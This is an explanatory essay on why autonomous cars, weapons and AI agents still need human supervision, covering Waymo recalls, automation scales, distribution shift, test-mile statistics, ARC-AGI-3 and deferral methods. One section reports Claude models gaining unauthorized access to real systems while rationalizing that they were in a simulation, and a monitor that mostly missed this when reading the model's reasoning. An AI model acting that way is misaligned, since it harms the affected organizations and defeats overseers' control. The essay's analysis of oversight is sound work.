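# Why autonomous systems still need human supervision: unknown situations, decisions reserved for people, and the ability to take over

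## What supervision means, and the three reasons given for it

Human supervision of autonomous systems means keeping a person able to approve, correct or stop a machine that can act by itself. These machines include driverless cars, aircraft, weapons, software that makes official decisions, and AI agents that carry out tasks on computers. Defenders of supervision usually give one of three reasons: machines may fail in situations nobody foresaw, law or morality may require a person to make certain decisions, and someone may have to take over from the machine. Critics reply that machines will no longer need supervision once they are good enough, or that supervision often achieves little and sometimes does harm.

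All three reasons apply to a recent driverless taxi failure. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its cars over how they behave at intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision involving a taxi that had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the recall at 4,488 cars, the whole fleet. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the notice.

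Waymo's cars could already respond to hand signals seven years earlier, as Salon's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers* (2019) reported. An officer who gives an order and then drops out of sight is harder to handle, and is at least a plausible example of an unknown situation, one that the designers did not anticipate and that the training and test data do not represent. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, imagines others, such as a person who is not an officer waving the car through a red light, or the police sending it on a detour that ends on a highway it is not allowed to enter.

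The same intersection also involves a reserved decision, meaning one that a person has to make. In a letter to Waymo, the US road safety regulator (NHTSA) lists failing to obey people authorized to direct traffic among the kinds of driving that probably break traffic law. A car may have to wait for the officer even when it has calculated that a gap in the traffic is safe.

If the car moves when it should not, somebody has to stop it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to give police and firefighters access to a manual override and to answer their calls within 30 seconds. Officers sometimes block the car's way instead. On 6 November 2026, the highway patrol was holding back freeway traffic near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo edged towards an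 opening beside the patrol cars, and the officers closed the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*).

### Who counts as a supervisor

An autonomous system is a machine or program that performs a set task by choosing and carrying out actions without a person directing each one. The US Defense Department similarly defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Providence's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary*, 2024). Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, contrast autonomy with automation, which applies fixed rules to predefined tasks and gives predictable results.

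Some writers include supervision in the definition of an autonomous system. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) quotes a definition in which human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and Li (2019) remarks in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* that in practice autonomy always has supervision. This is true if "some level" includes the engineer who wrote the software and the manager who can cancel the project, but defining supervision that broadly settles in advance whether such systems need it.

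It is more useful to define a supervisor narrowly, as a person with both the authority and the means to approve, correct or stop what an autonomous system does. The officer at the intersection has authority over the taxi, but may lack the means to stop it without an override or a patrol car to block its path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that when the driving software sends a request, a remote staff member can look through the car's cameras, answer a question, such as which lane a set of cones closes, or propose a path. The software then takes the answer into account but stays in control of the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that these staff do not watch the cars continuously and that the software can reject their advice. By this definition, someone who answers such a request is an adviser rather than a supervisor, but the managers who took the fleet off US freeways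 that November clearly are supervisors.

### Approving, watching and setting the rules

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If nobody can intervene while it runs, the human is out of the loop.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the terms suggest. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a hypothetical weapon whose operator helps frame the initial selection of targets. The weapon then chooses a specific target, and the operator has only a very short time to veto the attack. The operator is formally on the loop, but whether they control the weapon depends on what a person can do in that time. The paper treats this as a legal and ethical question as well as a technical one.

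People can also exercise authority before the system acts, by deciding how to build it and where to let it run. John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), separates overriding a system in operation from judging beforehand whether to deploy it, and argues that people must rely on the prior judgement wherever they lack the time, knowledge or skill to override. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes something similar for weapons, with a person giving directives in advance. Under California's new rules, officials also have this kind of authority, though they don't approve or watch individual manoeuvres. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, after which the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

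Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make the distinctions differently, using computability theory. They model the machine as a program that can pause and consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers, and the human is the oracle. A consultation is a "real query" only if the program can take different branches afterwards and those branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt the program does not count towards meeting this condition.

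Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three ways a program can involve a human. In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real query, so its result depends only on its input, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. Mathematically, such a program computes a total function. In endpoint action, which corresponds to a many-one reduction, the program makes exactly one real query and returns the answer as its output. In an involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction, it can make several queries, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, a route planner can present one route for the driver to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver from the choice of destination onwards.

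A person who must approve every action the system takes, but can only answer yes or no, is in the loop by the usual definition. Chiodo and colleagues classify that person as a trivial monitor, although they add that the power to stop a machine is still a crucial safety role.

### Two scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It grades how much of a decision the computer takes over. At level 1 the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. The computer lists options at level 2, suggests one at level 3 and selects one at level 4, but the person still decides whether to act. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves (in the loop), and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to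 stop it (on the loop). From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides the person should know. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job. The scale has no level for Waymo's remote assistance, in which the person suggests and the computer decides.

For road vehicles the common reference is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It sorts driving systems by who performs the driving task (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it) and who must respond when the system cannot continue. In the standard, "operational design domain" means the conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work, and "minimal risk condition" means a safe state, such as being stopped at the roadside. The level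 names in the table come from ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

| Level | What the system does | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | The driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
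| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, within its design domain | A person who stands ready, after the system's request |
| 4, High Driving Automation | Drives, within its design domain | The system, which reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Drives wherever a human could | The system |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) distinguishes driving from coping when the driving fails. A Level 3 system can drive but cannot always cope with a failure, so it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person responds. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that SAE's chart puts Level 3 among the levels that do not require human supervision. Calling Level 3 "unsupervised" is slightly misleading, because the person need not watch the road but must be ready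 to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the September revision of the standard, describes Level 5 as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive".

### What "necessary" can mean

Someone who calls a supervisor necessary may mean that outcomes are worse without one. Comparing the system's results with and without a supervisor tests this claim. The answer can differ from task to task and change with the next software update.

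The claim may instead be that a rule forbids the system to act without a human. California requires makers of light driverless vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver on board before testing for another 50,000 miles without one. During the earlier phase, the safety driver is required however well the car drives. The state could change the rule in response to crash statistics, but manufacturers must comply until it does.

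Human supervision can also be necessary in a narrower engineering sense, when the system has no other safe fallback. A Level 3 car needs a human in this sense because its design relies on that person when the system reaches its limits. Other designs have an automatic fallback, such as McDermid's example of a stock market that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Where switching off is dangerous, the system has to keep working until it reaches a safe state, which is much harder for some systems than for others. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port.

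A driverless taxi can be subject to supervision in one of these senses but not the others. It may crash less often than human drivers and be able to park itself when in trouble, but it must still stop for the officer.

### The arguments, premise by premise

Liu and Xu come close to giving all three reasons in one place. They warn that without effective human control, unforeseeable scenarios can lead AI systems into irreversible errors. They also report the principle that humans must have the final say over a weapon's lethal choices, and they require intervention mechanisms that work. They treat these as parts of meaningful human control, an ideal under which a system follows human reasons and others can trace its acts to a responsible person. Li's earlier case for supervising robots partly overlaps with theirs. Li cites the unreliability of complex machines, the sensitivity of deep learning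 to changes in its data, and the gaps in ethics and law for contested work such as surgery, but says little about taking back control. The International Committee of the Red Cross emphasizes that ability, calling for effective supervision of autonomous weapons together with timely intervention and deactivation, as *Meaningful human command* reports.

Taken apart, the reasons rest on different premises. The argument from unknown situations needs five:

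1. Situations that the designers did not anticipate will occur.
2. In some of them the algorithm will fail dangerously.
3. A person or the system itself can notice the failure in time.
4. A human being does better than the algorithm in those situations.
5. No automatic fallback does as well as the human.

If all five premises hold, outcomes are worse without a supervisor. The first two concern only the machine, and people who make the argument informally often stop there, although a machine's fallibility doesn't show that a human would help. Either a person who is watching notices the trouble, or the system estimates that it may get the case wrong and hands it over, which engineers call deferral. The last premise compares the supervisor with an alternative other than the failing algorithm, such as a simple routine that pulls over and stops.

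The argument from reserved decisions is shorter:

1. Law, policy or morality requires a human being to make some decisions.
2. A supervisor's approval of the system's proposal really is a human decision.

Together the premises imply that the system may act on such matters only with a supervisor's approval. The argument doesn't depend on error rates, so it could apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. If the first premise holds but the second fails, adding a supervisor does not satisfy the requirement. Either a person has to make the decision without relying on the system's proposal, or the system must not be involved.

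The argument from takeover (the passing of control from the system to a person, at the request of either) runs:

1. Control must sometimes pass from the system to a person.
2. The person can use it well in the time available.
3. The system lets control pass.

These premises imply that a system needs a supervisor who can take over. The supervisor may have to do so because of an unknown situation or a reserved decision, but also because a sensor has broken or a passenger has changed plans, so this argument is distinct from the other two. McDermid's conditions of time, knowledge and skill specify what the second premise requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned that premise in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The third premise depends partly on hardware, such as an override that a firefighter can reach. For an AI agent, it also depends on behaviour. The agent must be corrigible,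 which means that it accepts correction or shutdown and does not try to prevent it.

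## Why algorithms fail in situations nobody anticipated

The argument from unknown situations starts with two premises about the machine alone: it will encounter situations its designers did not anticipate, and its algorithm will fail dangerously in some of them. People usually defend both premises with examples of accidents, but many of those accidents happened in situations the designers knew about, so they support a different claim.

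### Rare, excluded and unforeseen situations

Children rarely run out from behind a parked van on any one street, but developers of driverless cars know that it happens. They can stage it on a test track, simulate it thousands of times and collect real examples as the fleet grows. If the car still responds wrongly, the developers had too few examples or a poor method, and more work may well fix either.

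Heavy snow poses another problem for a car meant for Phoenix. Its makers anticipated snow and excluded it from the operational design domain, so the car only has to detect the snow and then stop safely or request advice from remote staff. It can fail if it doesn't detect the snow, or if the storm starts while it is on a bridge with nowhere to pull over.

Developers cannot collect examples of a situation that nobody has thought of, or write a rule that makes the car stop when it occurs. A design domain excludes some of these situations by chance, because it limits the car to the places, speeds and weather that its makers listed. But others can occur within those limits, such as when an officer gives an order and then disappears behind a truck on a permitted street, while the car is driving at a permitted speed in sunshine.

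Whether a situation counts as unforeseen also depends on how much detail the description includes. Every developer is familiar with lane closures, but no two look exactly alike, so the same closure can count as familiar or new. The important question is whether a response that works in familiar cases still works in this one. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a set of puzzle games for testing AI on unfamiliar tasks, uses a practical criterion of this sort. It treats two games as too alike if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

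Once somebody has investigated an unforeseen situation, engineers can anticipate it. Waymo's engineers, for example, now know that an officer can drop out of sight. Surprises should therefore become rarer as a fleet gains experience, unless new ones arise just as fast or the company keeps expanding into new places.

### Distribution shift

Machine learning has a mathematical way of describing the problem. Suppose that each situation x turns up in the training data with probability P(x), and let L(x) be the system's loss in that situation, from 0 for a correct action to 1 for a completely wrong one. The average error under P is a sum over all situations:

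Err(P) = Σ P(x) · L(x)

After release, situations turn up with other probabilities, Q(x), and the average error becomes:

Err(Q) = Σ Q(x) · L(x)

Distribution shift is a change between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. When developers test a self-driving car on data from the same source as its training data, they measure its error rate under familiar conditions, but the safety of other road users depends on its error rate under the conditions it actually meets on the road.

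A low error under P does not by itself limit the error under Q. Suppose a car acts correctly in every scene except those with a closed lane, where it always does the wrong thing. If closed lanes make up one scene in 1,000 of the training data, Err(P) is 0.001. On a night of roadworks when half the scenes contain a closed lane, Err(Q) is 0.5. If the training data contained no closed lanes, Err(P) would be 0 and Err(Q) could be anything up to 1.

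A limit exists only if something ties Q to P. If no situation is more than w times as likely under Q as under P, then:

Err(Q) ≤ w · Err(P)

Another limit uses the distance d between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of situations:

Err(Q) ≤ Err(P) + d

On the night of roadworks, closed lanes are 500 times as likely as in the training data, so w is 500 and d is 0.499. Both formulas give a limit of 0.5, which equals the car's actual error, so neither w nor d alone can give a tighter limit.

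Using either formula requires knowing something about Q. Developers can learn this for rare but known cases, for instance by counting roadworks. They have nothing to count for an unforeseen situation, and if its probability under P is zero, w is infinite. The operational design domain is in effect an attempt to keep Q close to P by restricting the car to the kinds of places its data came from.

The formulas also depend on the right action in a given situation staying the same, and sometimes it changes. In nearly all training data, a red light means stop. When an officer waves traffic through a red light, the car's sensors may record almost the same scene, but the right action is to go.

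The mathematics allows a system to fail under a new distribution, but it does not imply that the system will. A car that learned in Phoenix may drive well in Austin, because the physics is the same and the traffic laws are similar.

### What test miles can establish

An obvious remedy for a possible difference between Q and P is to test the car on the real roads where it will work. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far a car would have to drive for this to prove anything.

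Suppose that a car causes a death with probability r on each mile, independently of the other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below r need a distance so long that a car with rate r would have no more than a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

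Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than that would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This is the most favourable case; if one death occurs along the way, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. In the version of the study published by the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that collecting it before release is impossible.

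A large operator can now accumulate the necessary test miles after release. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that Waymo's analysis of its crash record covers more than 270 million driverless miles. But a company that changes its software along the way has not tested a single system over that distance. Unless there is a reason to apply earlier results to a new version, the test mileage for that version starts at zero.

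The test miles must also match the conditions human drivers face. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, points out that the comparison holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions." In the notation above, the test has to sample from Q, which nobody can do for next year's roads.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything that engineers know about a car before it drives a mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message by a co-author of a follow-up paper, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence beforehand. It proposes the more realistic question of how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose a design is either ten times as safe as human drivers or twice as dangerous, and the cars then drive 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who began with a 10%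 suspicion that the design was dangerous should lower it to 1.4%, while one who began at 50% should lower it to 11%. Even with this approach, the message finds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Rare surprises are harder still to test for, because there may be many kinds of them. If there were 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each occurring once in a billion miles on average, a fleet would encounter about 240 of them in 275 million miles. Fixing all 240 would remove only about a quarter of the danger, and the remaining 760 kinds would together still occur about once every 1.3 million miles.

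Testing can at least show how large the remainder is. Good–Turing estimation divides the number of kinds of surprise that have occurred exactly once by the distance driven. In this example, about 209 kinds would have occurred once, giving 0.76 new surprises per million miles, which is the correct rate. As long as the roads don't change, a company can therefore estimate how often its cars will meet something new, but not what it will be.

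### The freeway closures

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break. On 11 November, the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit after finding that its driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the cars repeatedly entered work zones and that Waymo had already halted freeway rides once that year over safety problems.

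KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the faults. Waymo also stopped using freeways outside California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company told Fortune that no collisions or injuries had resulted.

Roadworks are among the most predictable hazards on a freeway, although something about the layout of this closure may have been new. Waymo's designers knew about work zones and had already dealt with safety problems on freeways that year. The closure is therefore much more like the child behind the van than the vanishing officer. It is good evidence that a leading system can fail in uncommon conditions after many millions of miles, but only indirect evidence about conditions that nobody has imagined. Since warnings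 did not prevent this failure, it seems optimistic to expect a system to do better in situations its designers had no warning about.

The three cars that entered the same closure may not have failed independently. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail in the same situations, so their failures can cluster, but the mileage calculation treats every mile as independent.

The DMV could not repair the software, so it changed Q by removing freeways from the cars' permitted domain. This reduced the probability of a car encountering a freeway closure to zero. However, Waymo's cars now cannot use open freeways either, and they can still encounter roadworks on city streets.

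### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access and were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

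When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it treated them mainly as operational mistakes, because the models had regularly referred to their surroundings as simulated. By September it had changed its view, because the models had tended to disregard or explain away plenty of evidence that the systems were real.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The researchers also re-ran the incident from various points with stronger hints that the setting was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

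Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake, but in most re-runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was within the scope of the exercise.

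One possible cause is distribution shift. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards this conclusion when they are uncertain, but it did not find a definite root cause. Its tests before release had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests and thinks other gaps probably remain.

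The incidents only partly support the premise that algorithms fail in unknown situations. A wrongly connected test machine is an ordinary accident that somebody could have foreseen, though nobody had tested for it. More importantly, Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence, since copies of it did so. Anthropic classifies the behaviour as misalignment, consisting of biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to pursue the task despite possible harm. The unfamiliar setting brought out a bad disposition that earlier tests had not revealed at this severity. A model may keep that disposition even if it gets better at working out where it is.

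The mistaken belief could also mislead other software. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems, itself built on a Claude model, over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

Training seems to help. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

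### Learning an unfamiliar game

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning, and make a plan.

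The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that players need only basic notions, such as that objects persist and can collide. They also deliberately made the private games used for scoring different from the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished on first sight. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that any one person could solve them all.

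The score measures how efficiently a player learns. On each level, the AI scores (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human needs and a is the number the AI needs. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human takes 10 scores 1%.

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the highest score among the leading models. *ARC-AGI-3* argued at the time that AI models' ability to reason was tied to what they already knew about a field, while people's was not. By July the top verified score had risen to 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

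Scores then jumped in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), though Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this was also in an adapted setup. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

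The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Neither change gives the model hints about the games, so the 100% score reflects its ability to learn them. Still, a thirty-point gap between two setups of the same model suggests that a buyer should test the product as well as the model inside it.

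Smaller systems can do much of this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs an open-source model without internet access. Its agents try short batches of actions, then record which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition without having been trained on the test games.

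These results refute the claim that algorithms always fail outside their training data. They are compatible with the formulas, because a system that learns as it goes still relies on a connection between old and new situations, though a much looser one. The new game does not have to resemble any earlier game, as long as its objects are stable and its actions have consistent effects.

### From games to the open world

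ARC Prize acknowledges that the test is tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and definite goals, and does not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Some of the differences bear directly on safety. A game waits while the player thinks, and a wrong move loses a few points, whereas a car on a freeway has seconds to react and cannot drive into a closure to find out whether it is real. A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows that the game is new, but in the Anthropic incidents most of the difficulty was recognizing that the situation differed from the description. The designers also discarded games that people could not solve, while real emergencies may have no solution.

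The games may also be more familiar to models than they were in March. Developers cannot see the private ones, but they know the format and could train models on imitations. ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, by accident or design. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched colours to the numbers that stand for them in the test's files, although the prompt had not mentioned this colour code. ARC Prize reports no comparable sign in its analysis of GPT-6 Astra.

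Progress on one unfamiliar task does not always carry over to another. Researchers at Duke University used a few public games to develop software that helps Opus 4.6 play. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Newer models depend less on such help, but the example shows that an ability can be uneven even when the average looks good.

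In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and considers the robustness of its new ability the key open question. A long-standing critic of the field, he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He may be right, but such forecasts have a poor recent record. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it solved, but GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many as people.

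### Which parts better technology could change

A better algorithm would not change the relation between P and Q or reduce the 275 million miles. Both are limits on what a given kind of evidence can establish, and they apply to any system. Engineers can get around them only by using other evidence, such as an understanding of why the system works, or by restricting where the system operates.

The likelihood of unanticipated situations depends on the environment. They will surely occur on public streets, where people keep doing new things, but on an enclosed metro line with platform doors they may be so rare that they are hardly a reason for human supervision. Regulators and operators can therefore make them less likely by changing the environment, without changing the algorithm.

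Whether an algorithm will fail dangerously in some unanticipated situations depends mostly on the state of the technology. There is good evidence today that cars and AI agents will, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March could no longer be used as evidence by the autumn. Mathematics supports the more modest claim that low average error and test miles without incident cannot rule out a dangerous failure in conditions unlike those of the test.

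That premise will still hold after the current models are replaced, but it also applies to people. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year covers about 400,000 miles in thirty years, a tiny fraction of what a robotaxi fleet covers, and nobody has tested that person on unforeseen situations either.

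## Whether a human supervisor makes up for those failures

An algorithm's failure in an unforeseen situation is a reason for human supervision only if someone notices the failure in time, a person then handles the situation better than the algorithm, and no automatic fallback would do as well.

### When a machine should ask for help

Often no one is watching an autonomous system when it runs into trouble. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars but do not monitor them continuously, so a car has to detect that it needs help and request it. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a system should request help.

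Suppose that a correct action costs nothing, a mistake costs E, and asking a person costs A. If the system has a probability q of being wrong, acting costs q · E on average. It should therefore ask when:

q · E > A, or equivalently q > A / E

A car might face a lane that cones only half block. If a mistake does 1,000 units of harm and a request for help does 10, mostly through delay, the car should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 1%. At a 3% chance, acting does 30 units of harm on average, so the car should ask. At 0.5%, acting does only 5, so it should drive on. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that this rule makes sense only if asking does more harm than a correct action and less than a mistake.

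The system only needs to determine whether q is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a choice between two answers where the penalty for asking is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake. The system should then answer whenever one option is more than 80% likely, whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

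Chow's rule gives every request the same fixed cost, however good or bad the person is at that kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, took the person's own error rate into account. Their method trains a classifier, which answers, together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If all mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert is free, the pair makes the fewest mistakes when the rejector defers under this condition:

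P(classifier's best answer is right) ≤ P(expert is right)

Both probabilities are for the individual case. The machine should keep a case it is 70% likely to get right if the expert's chance is 60%, and hand over a case it is 90% likely to get right if the expert's chance is 95%. Training the two parts together also lets a small model concentrate on the X-rays that a radiologist tends to misread, instead of learning to read all X-rays moderately well.

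The method learns from samples of the expert's past decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends it to experts who vary, but unknown situations are harder because neither the machine nor the expert has a track record in them, so the system has to guess how well each would perform.

### Confident mistakes

Suppose the car at the cones estimates a 0.1% chance that it is wrong, when the real chance is 50%. It expects a loss of 1 unit from acting and 10 units from asking, so it drives on. The true expected loss from acting is 500 units. The error that leads the car to the wrong decision also makes it confident, so it never asks for help. With a much lower threshold for asking, it would request help in many ordinary scenes, and a slightly more confident car would still not ask.

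*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the probabilities in Chow's rule are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. A typical classifier also divides all its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so one trained only on cars, cones and people has to classify a fallen wind turbine blade as one of them, and it may do so with high confidence.

Developers can make a system more or less likely to say it doesn't know. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". When the paper came out, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 26% wrong, and gave nearly as many correct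 answers. If the penalty is 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a declined question, the older model's average penalty is 0.75 and the newer one's is 0.36.

That improvement was on the kind of question developers knew how to test. In Anthropic's security exercises, Claude Mythos 5 carried on although copies of it could often tell that the system was real, so a model can fail to ask for help even when it has the information it needs to do so.

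### Recognizing the unfamiliar

Engineers can add a separate alarm that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It is difficult because engineers have no examples of situations they didn't anticipate, so the alarm has to learn from familiar examples only.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined when a system can, in principle, learn to detect unfamiliar data. They imagine a collection of possible worlds, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more familiar data from any of these worlds, approaches the lowest error its type of detector could achieve in that world.

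If the collection includes every possible world, they prove that no algorithm can do this, except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap, which means that different situations can look the same to the system. For example, an empty intersection and one where an officer has just stepped behind a truck can produce the same camera image. The best response depends on how often each situation occurs, and the system cannot learn that from training data without any hidden officers.

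Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for worlds in which no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar. It rests on three assumptions about the available detectors:

- They have limited flexibility. Technically, their VC dimension is finite, which means that there is a largest number of inputs they can sort into "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in every possible way.
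- For any input, at least one of them would flag it as unfamiliar.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs one of them can accept as familiar.

According to one analysis, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs that don't overlap with familiar ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but it can produce so many different images that this offers little practical reassurance.

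The theorems show that every algorithm fails in some possible world, but a particular alarm could still work well on the streets of Phoenix. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they obtained similar impossibility results for a measure that does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. They advise against expecting any one detector to work everywhere.

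Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability, so that the amount of training data needed can differ from world to world. If every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance from every familiar one, an alarm can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as it collects more examples. They show that without such a gap, detection can remain impossible even under their looser definition. They suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well on standard tests because the familiar and unfamiliar inputs in those tests are well separated.

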